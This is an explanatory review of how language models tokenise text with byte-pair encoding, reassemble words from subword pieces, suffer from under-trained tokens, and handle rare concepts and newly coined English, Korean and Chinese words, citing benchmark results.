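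Sennrich and colleagues tested a system of this kind on translation from English into German. Even with 500,000 German words on its list, it scored zero on the 1,168 words in the reference translations that never appeared in its training text. Engineers often added a dictionary, and if the dictionary lacked a word, they copied it unchanged into the translation. Copying works well for names when both languages use the same alphabet. It raised the score on unseen words to 36.8 percent for German but only 6.6 percent for Russian, where names usually need respelling.

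### Byte-pair encoding

Sennrich and colleagues replaced the list of words with a list of word pieces. To build that list, they adapted byte-pair encoding, a data compression method from 1994. The algorithm starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a training text.

Take a text that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters e and s are neighbours in every "newest" and every "widest", so that pair occurs 6 + 3 = 9 times. The full count is:

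| Pair | Words that contain it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| e+s, s+t | newest, widest | 9 each |
| w+e | lower, newest | 8 |
| l+o, o+w | low, lower | 7 each |
| n+e, e+w | newest | 6 each |
| w+i, i+d, d+e | widest | 3 each |
| e+r | lower | 2 |

The first four merges are:

1. e + s → "es" (9 times). The pair s+t is equally common, and the algorithm takes the one it meets first.
2. es + t → "est" (9 times).
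3. l + o → "lo" (7 times). The pair w+e has dropped from 8 to 2, because the w in "newest" now stands next to "est".
4. lo + w → "low" (7 times).

The text is now "low", "low-e-r", "n-e-w-est" and "w-i-d-est". The list contains the ten original letters and four longer pieces. Developers choose the number of merges, and for a real model they make tens or hundreds of thousands.

The word "lowest" does not occur in the text. To encode it, the tokeniser (the program that turns text into tokens) splits it into letters and applies the same merges in the same order:

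l o w e s t → l o w es t → l o w est → lo w est → low est

A model with no token for "lowest" has what it needs to interpret the word from its pieces if it has learned what "low" means and what "est" does in "newest" and "widest". Many rare words can be interpreted from their parts in this way. Sennrich and colleagues counted 56 compounds in a sample of 100 rare words from their German training text. A translator can often translate a compound part by part, as with *Sonnensystem* ("sun system"), the German word for the solar system.

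Other words are split into pieces that give no clue to their meaning. One of the systems in the same study split "asinine" into "as", "in" and "ine", and translated "asinine situation" as *Asinin-Situation* instead of *dumme Situation* ("stupid situation"). Another example was *rakfisk*, a Norwegian dish of fermented fish. *Fisk* is Norwegian for "fish", but the tokeniser broke it up by splitting the word into "rak", "f" and "isk". Russian translators respell the name in Russian letters. A system can learn to do that from spelling alone, so a correct translation would not be evidence that it connects the word with food.

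### Bytes as a last resort

A token list built from letters can still lack a character, such as a new emoji or a rare Chinese one. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and UTF-8, the usual standard, encodes each character as one to four bytes. A tokeniser with byte fallback has a token for each byte and uses these tokens to spell any character it lacks. Byte-level versions of byte-pair encoding, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, start from bytes instead of letters, so they need no unknown symbol.

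Even this can go wrong. Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the tokeniser of StarCoder2, a model for programming code, lacks one of the bytes that UTF-8 can use. When that byte appears in the input, the tokeniser replaces it with the end-of-document marker.

Tokenisers often split scripts that are rare in their training text into very small pieces. According to measurements in *MUTANT*, the Llama 4 tokeniser needs about 1.3 tokens for an average English word and 10.5 for a word of Oriya, a language of eastern India. An Oriya letter takes three bytes and the average token covers only 1.6, so a typical token is about half a letter. No information is lost, but the model has to put together the letters as well as the word.

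Some researchers have dropped the token list and built models that read bytes directly. This avoids badly chosen tokens but makes the input much longer. The German training text that Sennrich and colleagues used had about 100 million words, which became 112 million tokens with byte-pair encoding and 550 million when split into characters. Since a language model does some computation for every token, reading single characters or bytes is slow unless the design compensates. Some designs do this with special first and last layers, and others vary the amount of computation across the text.

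In 2024, Land and Bartolo wrote that few developers had adopted such models. In mid-2026, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) still described splitting text into subword tokens as near-universal.

### How a network puts a word back together

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Models usually handle such words without difficulty, but they have to combine the pieces to do so. Both parts of a transformer layer can contribute. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the state at each token separately. The network doesn't have the whole word until it receives the last piece.

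Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for a representation of the whole word at that point, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They took 10,000 English words that the tokeniser splits and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping first pieces at the beginning and last pieces at the end. They trained a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords using the model's internal state at the last piece. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89 percent at layer 13. Using the state at the second-to-last piece, it reached only 61 percent, so the difference between words and nonwords depends largely on the word being complete.

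The classifier shows that the model distinguishes words from nonwords, but not that it has identified the particular word. To test that, the researchers prompted the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word in the prompt with the state from the word's last piece. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word in 64 percent of cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon" much larger than its token list.

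For 22.6 percent of the words, the test failed at every layer. The model may never have learned some of these words. But the test uses only the state at one piece, and the model may represent the meaning of some words using several pieces at once.

The model also uses the words it assembles. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries in two and asked the model for their capitals, and it got 88 percent right. They then removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the country's full name, which occurred in about 5 percent of layers. Accuracy fell to 41 percent, compared with 74 percent when they removed the same number of outputs at random.

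As a representation of the whole word forms, its pieces become harder to detect. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. At the last piece of a word, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, but it did not drop this way at other tokens. This erasure is weaker than the kind the unknown symbol caused, because different prompts still lead to different states, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, even when the probes can no longer find the pieces.

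Feucht and colleagues also tried to use the effect to list a model's inner vocabulary. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they extracted about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, and 45 percent of these were words or names made of several tokens. However, the method found less than 2 percent of the multi-token words in those articles, and for Llama 3 only 5 percent of the extracted sequences were words or names. They call their evidence preliminary, and the method can't yet reliably show which words a model has.

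Busigin and Pinter later traced this assembly in more detail by splitting words that normally have a single token and comparing the result with the model's state for the unsplit word. In Llama 2, "po-or" ends up very close to "poor", but "err-or" does not end up close to "error". They copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. Over 6,409 such pairs, copying it at the second layer alone moved the state 53 percent of the way towards the successful run's word.

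They also compared words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which are both split after "fo". Copying the attention output now made almost no difference, but copying the feed-forward output of the same layer again closed 53 percent of the gap. Attention evidently brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models also reconstruct words from text split into single characters.

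The two studies disagree about what the feed-forward network does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word from memory. Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the strength of its output and found that the match with the whole word improved just as gradually, which they take as evidence against a lookup. The difference matters for unfamiliar words because a lookup can return only words that the model stored in training, while a network that combines pieces would produce something for any combination, useful or not. Busigin and Pinter tested only words common enough to have their own token, so their experiment can't settle the question for rare words.

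A model can fail to assemble even a familiar word from its pieces. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 continued much as it did after the unsplit word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", which looks more natural to an English speaker, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

### Tokens with almost no training

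A string can also have its own token that hardly ever appears in the model's training data. Byte-pair encoding creates some of these tokens. After the four merges above, "es" and "lo" remain on the list but no longer occur in the text, because every "es" has become part of "est" and every "lo" part of "low". The single letters l, o, s and t no longer occur either. A model trained on that text would get no training on any of these tokens. If someone then typed "lost", the tokeniser would split it into "lo", "s" and "t", all of which would be new to the model.

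A second cause is that developers train the tokeniser separately from the model, usually on less text. Any string that is common in that text gets a token, even if the model's own training data hardly contains it. Land and Bartolo traced several of StarCoder2's longest tokens to a single document, which illustrated the maximum length of a Java variable name by running together the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum".

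Comparisons between models that share a token list show how much the training data affects the number of under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo tested about 1,000 suspect tokens in each model. GPT-NeoX and its tokeniser learned from the same text, and only 10 of the suspects were under-trained. OLMo uses nearly the same list but learned from different text, and it had more than 170. The largest GPT-2 had 67, while GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's list with other training data, had 200.

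Their method starts from the embeddings. Many models have separate embeddings for reading and predicting tokens. In training, an input embedding changes when its token occurs in the text. Otherwise, usually only weight decay changes it, a routine step that shrinks a model's numbers slightly, so the embedding of an unused token stays small or shrinks towards zero. A very small input embedding therefore suggests that the token was rarely or never used in training.

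Output embeddings give another. At each step, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others, by moving their output embeddings slightly away from the model's current state. An unused token is never the correct one, so its embedding only ever moves away. All unused tokens therefore drift in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo, whose method the *MUTANT* researchers followed with their dummy tokens, average the output embeddings of a set R of tokens that never occur in training:

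u = (1/|R|) · Σ eᵢ, summed over the tokens i in R

They then calculate how far the direction of each token's embedding e is from that of u:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means the token resembles an untrained one. Land and Bartolo use this measure for models with a single set of embeddings. For most other models, they use the length of the input embedding. They take the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens and prompt the model to repeat each one. They count a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1 percent.

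OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check the method against it. Both measures closely followed how often each token occurred in the data. They also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 failed. Testing only the most suspicious 2 percent had found 175 of these, so the shortlist missed 16.

In most of the models studied, between 0.1 and 1 percent of tokens were under-trained. The count ranged from 6 in AI21's Jamba to 3,161 in Google's Gemma 2B, which has a token list about four times as long. The count also depends on the model's training, since Gemma 7B has the same list as Gemma 2B but had only 800 under-trained tokens.

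When a model is given one of these tokens, it may write something else and fail to detect the difference. Land and Bartolo saw this in OpenAI's models before GPT-4o. Those models also sometimes repeated themselves endlessly. In GPT-4o, one Chinese character appeared to make the model end its answer. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that a user could easily miss. Asked about "fort awesome", a model described the intended library of icons. Asked about "fortawesome", which has its own token, it described a game about building forts. *GlitchPatch* also cites users' reports of similar trouble in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

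Tang and colleagues count far more faulty tokens than Land and Bartolo, an average of 14.9 percent of the token list across ten models. The two figures are not comparable, because Tang and colleagues include every token that a model fails to repeat or spell, or whose letters it miscounts, and a model can miscount the letters of a word it otherwise handles correctly.

Their repair leaves the model's weights unchanged and spells the same text with other tokens from the list, choosing for each faulty token a replacement that works in tests. This fixed 85 percent of the faulty tokens. In five of the models, it also raised accuracy from 44 to 69 percent on questions about things whose names contained such tokens. Because the weights had not changed, a model that newly answered a question correctly already had the knowledge it needed and had failed to reach it from the original token.

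Developers can also avoid many of these tokens when they build the list. *MUTANT* stopped ordinary merging when the list reached 90 percent of its planned size, then filled the rest with common phrases such as "in the morning" instead of increasingly rare word pieces. Its model had far fewer tokens that looked untrained than a model with an ordinary list of similar size.

For programming code, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, changed the rule for choosing the next merge. Ordinary byte-pair encoding ranks a pair by its frequency F. Their best version ranks it by

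F · log R · L

where R is the number of software projects that contain the pair and L is the number of programming languages. A name that occurs thousands of times in a single project scores zero, because log 1 = 0. In small test models, the number of confirmed under-trained tokens fell from 640 to 44, out of 646 tested each time. Most of those left were fragments like "OOLEAN", which the algorithm needs in order to build "BOOLEAN".

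A better token list makes words easier for a model to read but doesn't supply their meanings. The nonwords in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment consisted entirely of pieces of real words, and a model can copy such a string even though it means nothing. A model can also copy a real word whose concept it lacks. With a byte-level tokeniser, the atom-only system could write "carbon-14" correctly, but it would still record carbon-12 and carbon-14 as the same type 6.

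## How do models handle rare concepts and newly coined words?

In general, the more often something appeared in a model's training data, the better the model handles it. Words coined after training ended don't appear in that data at all, and models can define few of them. Seeing the word used in one sentence helps a lot, though, and models can often work out a word whose parts reveal its meaning. When they get a word wrong, they often give a definition that would fit a different word.

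### Frequency in the training data

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to measure how well models learn rare facts. For each factual question, they counted the training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. Models that could look up relevant documents depended less on what they had seen in training.

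In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao and colleagues reported a similar relation for models that match images with text, such as CLIP. They estimated how often a concept appeared in the image-caption pairs of several training collections, the largest with about 400 million pairs, and compared this with the models' performance on the concept. To improve by equal steps, the models needed exponentially more examples. In rough terms,

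accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ n

where n is the number of training examples of the concept, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Suppose b is 10 percentage points. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 then adds 10 points, and the next 10 points take another 9,000 examples. A developer who simply gathers more of the web has to gather about ten times as much of everything to get ten times as many pictures of a rare bird.

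Building larger models has not removed the problem. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe persistent failures on knowledge that is rare, specialised, recent or particular to one culture. Whole languages can be rare too. Chang and Bafna (2025), in *ChiKhaPo*, tested basic vocabulary in more than 2,700 languages, and the six leading models they tried struggled. Scores depended partly on how much text and other resources were available in a language.

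Much of this evidence is indirect because developers seldom publish their training data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of 32 models on 1,094 questions about rare knowledge, instead uses counts from a public text collection, so it treats its findings on exposure as associations. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a more direct method, which tracks models as they train on known text. For every 20,000 training steps, the researchers record how often a fact's subject and answer appeared together, which facts the model learned, and which it forgot.

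### New words in English

Newly coined words allow a cleaner test, since a model can't have seen a word coined after its training cutoff. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) collects 2,505 English words and phrases that emerged around 2020 to 2023. Some name new things, like "long covid", and some combine existing pieces, like "doomscrolling". Others are old words with a new meaning, like "ice", which can now refer to petrol and diesel cars that occupy charging spots for electric ones.

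The researchers first had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation systems translate 100 sentences containing new words into Chinese. The systems translated 34 to 47 percent of the sentences correctly. When the researchers replaced the new word in each sentence with an ordinary one that also fitted, this rose to between 67 and 73 percent. A single word therefore caused much of the difficulty, but the replacements were not exact synonyms, so some of the revised sentences may also have been easier for other reasons.

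Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. Words for new things raised perplexity most, yet models defined and translated these words best. Old words with new meanings gave the lowest perplexity and the worst definitions and translations. The word "ice", for example, is common in training text, so a sentence that contains it can have low perplexity even when the word has a new meaning. Low perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a model has the right concept.

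### KoAGE: Korean words before and after the training cutoff

Zheng and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they did not separate results for words that appeared before each model's cutoff from results for words that appeared after it. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) did so for Korean in *KoAGE*, collecting 4,271 new words and phrases and dating the first known use of each. More than two-thirds came from seven books on Korean neologisms. The rest came from automatic searches of 12.8 million documents and of the web, in which language models judged whether each candidate was new at the time. A human checker accepted 95.5 percent of a sample from these searches. Of the dates the researchers could compare with lexicographers' dates, 90 percent agreed to within a year.

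They tested 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026 on words from 2020 onwards. In one test the model had to define a word that it saw alone, and in another it also saw one sentence in which someone had used the word. A third test gave it a sentence with a blank and four words to choose from. A language model from a different company graded the definitions as exact, partial or wrong. Only exact ones counted, and "don't know" counted as wrong. The average scores, in percent, were:

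| Test | Proprietary, before cutoff | Proprietary, after cutoff | Open-weight, before cutoff | Open-weight, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word alone | 34.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| Define it with one example sentence | 51.7 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| Choose the word for a blank | 91.1 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 59.8 |

The thirteen proprietary models include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored lower, perhaps largely because they are all fairly small. Gemini 3 Flash was the best at defining words alone, scoring 64.9 percent on words from before its cutoff and 25.8 percent on later ones.

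The drop remains when the researchers count only words that appeared at least a year after the cutoff. The proprietary models with such words in the test defined 10.1 percent of them. Scores for the newest individual models are rough, though, because few words are recent enough to test them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with a cutoff in March 2026, had only 72.

Models know little even about words that appeared shortly before their training cutoff. In an analysis of five models, each defined only 13 to 30 percent of the words from its cutoff year. This fits the pattern that models know less about rarer words, since a word that appeared a few months before the cutoff had little time to spread through the training text.

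Kim and colleagues also tested that relation directly, with five models from 2025 and 2026. They counted the documents in their own collection that mentioned each word by the model's cutoff year. Among words of similar age, models were better at defining those with more mentions. In a combined analysis, accuracy was 5.5 percentage points higher for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of mentions, and 3.5 points higher for each extra year of age. So the pattern that Kandpal and colleagues found for facts in 2022 holds for much newer models, at least with Korean words.

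The size of the effect of age is uncertain. The newest words appeared in a median of only 6 documents and the oldest in 14, and the 12.8 million documents searched are a small sample of the text that such models train on. Some of the apparent effect of age may come from mentions that the sample missed.

Web access makes up for much of what training lacks. Of 46 words that were too new for three of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol defined 22 percent from the word alone, 41 percent with an example sentence and 72 percent with web search. For nine of the words, none of the three models gave an exact definition even with search.

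### Why choosing a word proves less than defining it

The models chose the right word for a blank far more often than they could define it. Guessing explains little of the difference. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 83.3 percent then corresponds to k ≈ 0.78, or about 78 percent, still far above the 31.2 percent of later words that the same models could define from an example.

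Elimination may explain more of the correct choices. If a model has learned the other three words and none of them fits, it can choose the fourth without having learned anything about it. The proprietary models chose correctly for 85.9 percent of the words they had failed to define.

Choosing also takes less precise knowledge than defining. If a model gathers from the surrounding sentence that a word means some kind of holiday, it can fill the blank when the other options are a tax, a soup and a haircut, but it can't define the word exactly. Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that this difference matters a good deal, because the models often had a rough idea of a word but not an exact one. On the words that appeared in both tests, proprietary models gave exact definitions from an example sentence in 50.3 percent of cases and at least partly correct ones in 80.6 percent, not far below the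 90.4 percent for choosing.

Multiple-choice scores probably also depend on the wrong options. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test built from 1,785 Korean words found in newspapers. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-5.4, was right 66 percent of the time. EXAONE 3.5, a small model, scored 47 percent on KoNeoBench but 75.5 percent on KoAGE. The two tests use different words and sentences, but they also differ in their wrong options. KoNeoBench includes wrong answers that are plausible in context, while for KoAGE, Kim and colleagues used a second model to find wrong answers that could fill the blank, then replaced them.

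A correct definition is stronger evidence, though it doesn't guarantee that the model can use the word. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the 100 words in their translation experiment by having it fill in a blank, write a definition, and judge whether a given definition was correct. GPT-4 passed all three tests for 64 of the words, but it correctly translated only 53 percent of the sentences containing those words.

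### Which new words are hardest

Kim and colleagues also compared words by the way speakers had formed them. For words from before the cutoff, the proprietary models' average scores were:

| Type of word | Defined alone (%) | Defined with one sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | 23.1 | 41.3 |
| Blend | 28.0 | 50.6 |
| Compound | 36.0 | 51.5 |
| Borrowing | 36.5 | 57.1 |
| Sequence of nouns | 39.3 | 53.4 |
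| Word with a prefix or suffix | 39.4 | 55.5 |
| Noun with a modifier | 45.0 | 61.0 |

Abbreviations and blends are hardest because they keep only small parts of the words they come from. *Gapbunssa*, a sudden awkward silence, keeps one syllable from each of three words. *Hokangseu*, a holiday spent at a hotel, joins pieces of "hotel" and the French *vacances*. The example sentence raised accuracy most for blends, by almost 23 points. It added only 14 points for sequences of nouns, whose parts already show much of the meaning.

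KoNeoBench tests whether models can recover the source words of abbreviations and blends. *Danmato*, for example, comes from *dalda*, "to be sweet", and "tomato". Lee and colleagues gave the models 396 of these words and measured the share of source words they found and the share of their answers that were right. GPT-5.4 scored highest on a combined measure, with just under 50 out of 100. Linguistics students beat GPT-5.4 on a sample of the same words.

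In another KoAGE test, models had to identify how a word was formed, first from the word alone and then with its definition. The definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy from 48.5 to 59.3 percent for words from after the cutoff, but only from 53.9 to 57.2 percent for earlier words. Kim and colleagues conclude that once a model has analysed a familiar word wrongly, a correct definition does little to change the analysis.

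A simpler explanation for part of this is that a definition can't add much if the model already knows it. Among earlier words, definitions added 0.2 points for those the models had defined correctly and 5.3 points for those they had not. A follow-up test gives the researchers' view more support. When three leading models also received the pieces that made up each word, they corrected only 20 to 31 percent of the earlier words they still had wrong. Even so, the errors that remained after every kind of help were mostly in borderline cases, where human annotators also disagree.

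KoAGE also tests whether models can coin words. Given the source material of an unfamiliar Korean word, proprietary models produced the same word as Korean speakers 37 percent of the time. Single models usually used the same method of formation even when they produced a different word. In a second test, four copies of a model chatted as members of an online community that had no name for something. The proprietary models settled on a shared name in 69 percent of sessions, and 32 percent of the names were abbreviations, compared with 16 percent of the human words. The prompt described the community and listed ways of forming Korean words. Without this help, the models that the researchers tried rarely coined anything.

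### What models do when they fail

Models sometimes misinterpret a new word by inferring its meaning from its parts. "Doomscrolling" means spending too long reading bad news online, but one translation system translated it into Chinese as "doom rolling". In NEO-BENCH, about 14 percent of the translations of sentences with new words were too literal in this way. The first two syllables of the Korean word *naesegabul* happen to spell a word for the afterlife, and the last two a word for an advance on wages. Kim and colleagues found that a model combined these meanings, but the word comes from a different phrase. Such answers can look well reasoned because the model has split the word in a sensible place.

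In other cases a model substitutes a related word that is more familiar. Chang and Bafna give the example of a model that had to supply the Basque for "win" and answered with the Spanish *ganar*. Models in NEO-BENCH made a similar error with old words that had gained new meanings, which they tended to define and translate by their most common meaning. When models chose wrongly in fill-in-the-blank tests, they had usually found the right area of meaning but missed a distinction within it. Proprietary models' wrong choices in KoAGE were near-synonyms in 48 percent of cases, other new words of the same type in 43 percent, and expressions that the researchers had rejected as neologisms in only 9 percent. Most wrong choices in KoNeoBench were also plausible and close in meaning to the right answer.

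A model may even replace a word it can define with one of similar meaning. Chinese internet users often disguise a phrase by writing it with characters or numbers that sound similar, such as 886 for "bye-bye". *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 new Chinese expressions of various kinds. The best, Kimi K2.5, defined 67.7 percent correctly, and GPT-5.1 defined 50.9 percent. The models also had to recover the original phrases behind the disguised ones. Kimi K2.5 correctly defined many phrases disguised with similar-sounding characters, but failed to recover the original for 28 percent of those. One of them stands for "lose one's wits", and the model gave the word for dementia instead. Across the models, the most common error was to give another expression with a similar meaning, or an explanation, instead of the original phrase.

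Finally, a model may give a typical answer for the kind of question asked. An "angel shot" is a code that tells a bartender a customer is unsafe and needs help. A model tested in NEO-BENCH defined it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream in a shot glass. The word "shot" could have suggested a drink, but nothing in the name suggests whiskey or cream, so the model filled in plausible details for such a drink.

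### The drift toward a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied a more general tendency that could contribute to such answers. They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as handwritten digits rotated further and further from upright. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to drift toward a single constant value. Many researchers had expected the networks to behave erratically and be confidently wrong on such inputs.

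That value was often close to the best prediction that a network could make without looking at the input at all. Write yᵢ for the correct answer to the i-th of N training examples, and L for the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The best constant prediction is

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ)

For a classifier trained with the usual loss, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 70 percent of the training pictures showed cats and 30 percent dogs, f* would give every picture a 0.7 probability of being a cat. For a network that predicts a number and is penalised by the square of its error, f* is the average of the training answers.

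The explanation lies in how a layer of the network combines its input with fixed numbers. A typical layer computes

σ(Wφ(x) + b)

where φ(x) is the representation of the input x that reaches the layer, W is the layer's weights, b is a set of constants that are the same for every input, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The representation of a familiar input lies largely along the directions to which W responds most strongly. With unfamiliar inputs, less of the representation lies along these directions, so Wφ(x) becomes smaller, especially in the later layers. As it approaches zero, the result approaches σ(b), which does not depend on x. When the researchers calculated what the networks would output from the constants alone, the result closely matched f*.

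This is a gradual version of the erased distinction. Two very different unfamiliar inputs may leave nearly the same state in the late layers, so the network gives nearly the same answer to both. Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift, including adversarial inputs (inputs deliberately altered to mislead a network), and they can't fully explain when the drift will happen.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang and colleagues found a related effect in language models. They trained the models further on questions and answers, some about unfamiliar things. As new questions became less familiar, the models' answers drifted toward the typical answers to the unfamiliar training questions. Changing only how the training treated those questions changed the models' fallback response, which could be a random guess or a refusal to answer.

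These experiments make it less surprising that models give typical answers to unknown words, but they don't show that the drift causes those answers. When a sentence contains one new word, the familiar words around it can still steer the answer. The drift seems more likely to be the cause when a model is given the word alone, as with "angel shot". Even then, the model responded to part of the name, since it described a shot and not just any drink.

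### Building rare cases from common ones

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tests whether a model fails completely on a pattern it has never seen, as it would if performance depended only on how often it had seen something. The pattern is an unusual English construction, "a beautiful five days", which puts "a" before a plural noun and the adjective before the number, where English normally has "five beautiful days".

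The researchers trained small language models on about 100 million words of text, roughly as much as a person might encounter. The text contained 2,448 detected examples of the construction, in about 0.02 percent of its sentences and other utterances. They trained other models on the same text with these examples removed. They then tested both groups on 2,027 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable, comparing each correct phrase with four faulty versions: one with the adjective and number swapped, and one each without the article, the adjective or the number.

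A phrase can be improbable simply because its words are rare, so the researchers corrected for this. They scored a phrase C by

score(C) = (1 / |C|) · log [ p(C | preceding words) / p₀(C) ]

where |C| is the length of the phrase, p is the probability that the model gives it and p₀ is the probability based only on how common its tokens are. A model passed an item if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty ones.

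Models that had seen the construction passed about 70 percent of the items, and models trained without it still passed 47 percent. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But all four involve the same correct phrase, and a random ranking of the five phrases would put it first 20 percent of the time. The 47 percent result is well above that too. Simple models that predict a word from only the one or three words before it passed none of the items.

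The search for examples could have missed a few, so the researchers tested whether missed examples might explain the result. They replaced 300 of the genuine examples with an ungrammatical order, such as "five beautiful a days", and kept the rest. If a few hundred examples were enough to teach a construction, the models should have learned the ungrammatical order too, but the researchers' conclusions did not change. In a separate comparison, models trained on "five beautiful a days" throughout passed 37 percent of the tests on that order, while models that had never seen the real construction passed 47 percent of the tests on it. Something else in ordinary English must have helped the models with the real construction.

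Misra and Mahowald looked for that help in related phrases, such as "a few days is all we need", where a plural noun also behaves as a singular. When they also removed such phrases from the training data, the models gave the unseen construction a 36.5 percent lower probability on average. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text had little effect. Models that saw the construction with many different adjectives, numbers and nouns also handled new examples better than models that saw a few combinations repeatedly.

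The experiment tests word order, and a model could prefer the right order without understanding what the construction means. KoAGE provides some evidence about meaning. Among words that appeared after their training cutoffs, the proprietary models defined 19.5 percent of those whose parts made the meaning clear, but only 1.9 percent of the most opaque ones. The models had probably seen neither kind in training, so the difference suggests that they worked out the clearer meanings from familiar parts.

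To define an opaque word, a model needs other information, such as examples of its use. Zhao and colleagues took 1,058 Chinese expressions that three leading models had all failed to define and added example sentences. With one sentence per expression, the models correctly defined 37 to 50 percent of them, and with three, 53 to 67 percent. A language model wrote the sentences using the definitions, so they may reveal more about an expression's meaning than ordinary use would.

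## Can a model tell that it lacks a concept?

A model can often detect that a name or an object is unfamiliar, and developers can train it to decline to answer in those cases. Detecting a missing concept is harder because the inputs that require it may look familiar. If two inputs produce the same internal state, the model can't tell them apart, and neither can a detector that relies on that state.

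### Indirect signs

A model has to rely on indirect signs that it lacks a concept. An input may be unlike anything in its training data, its predictions may turn out wrong, or it may give different answers when someone repeats a question, as can happen when a model makes up a date of birth.

Suppose the atom-only system receives a diamond made entirely of carbon-14. Its record shows type-6 objects, each bonded to four others, so nothing is unfamiliar. If someone asks ten times whether the diamond is ordinary, the system gives the same answer each time. It could detect the problem only by weight, and only if it predicts weights and has a scale. It would expect about 12 units of mass per atom and measure 14, an error of one-sixth. If just one atom in a one-carat diamond were carbon-14, the difference would be far too small for any scale to measure, because the diamond has about 10²² atoms.

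Even a large error shows only that something is wrong. The scale may be faulty, or the system may have miscounted the atoms.

### Novelty detection in image classifiers

Researchers have studied for years how image classifiers handle unfamiliar images. An ordinary classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of classes, so a picture of anything else still gets a label from the list. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) describes the deep networks of the time as designed for such closed sets. One remedy is to reject any image whose highest probability falls below a threshold. This helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", artificial pictures that networks label with high confidence.

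The problem matters because new classes keep appearing. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) mentions newly discovered species and new vehicles such as hoverboards and electric unicycles. New classes are often easy to find when people choose the measurements. In one set of iris measurements, the species *setosa* has much shorter petals than *versicolor* and *virginica*, so an algorithm trained only on those two would place *setosa* flowers far from all its examples. This works because a person decided to measure petals, whereas a deep network learns its own features, and its training favours those that help distinguish its known classes.

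The last step of such a network turns features into a score for each class, called a logit:

ℓₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ zⱼ

Here zⱼ is how strongly the image activates feature j, and wₖⱼ is how much that feature counts for or against class k. A simple novelty detector flags an image if its highest logit is low. According to Dietterich and Guyer, Vaze and colleagues found in 2021 that this detector matched more elaborate methods, provided the classifier was well trained.

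According to Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, the detector succeeds mainly because the new object lacks familiar features, not because the detector has found new ones. In one test, they trained a network on six of the ten classes in a standard collection of small photographs. Images from those six classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, and images from the other four only about 6. Kang and colleagues later saw a similar weakening in their networks as inputs became less familiar.

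In a second test, the researchers trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, buses and sofas. They blurred the object in each picture and left the background sharp to see which features depended on the object. They could then calculate how much less each kind of feature contributed to the highest logit for a new object than it did, on average, for known ones.

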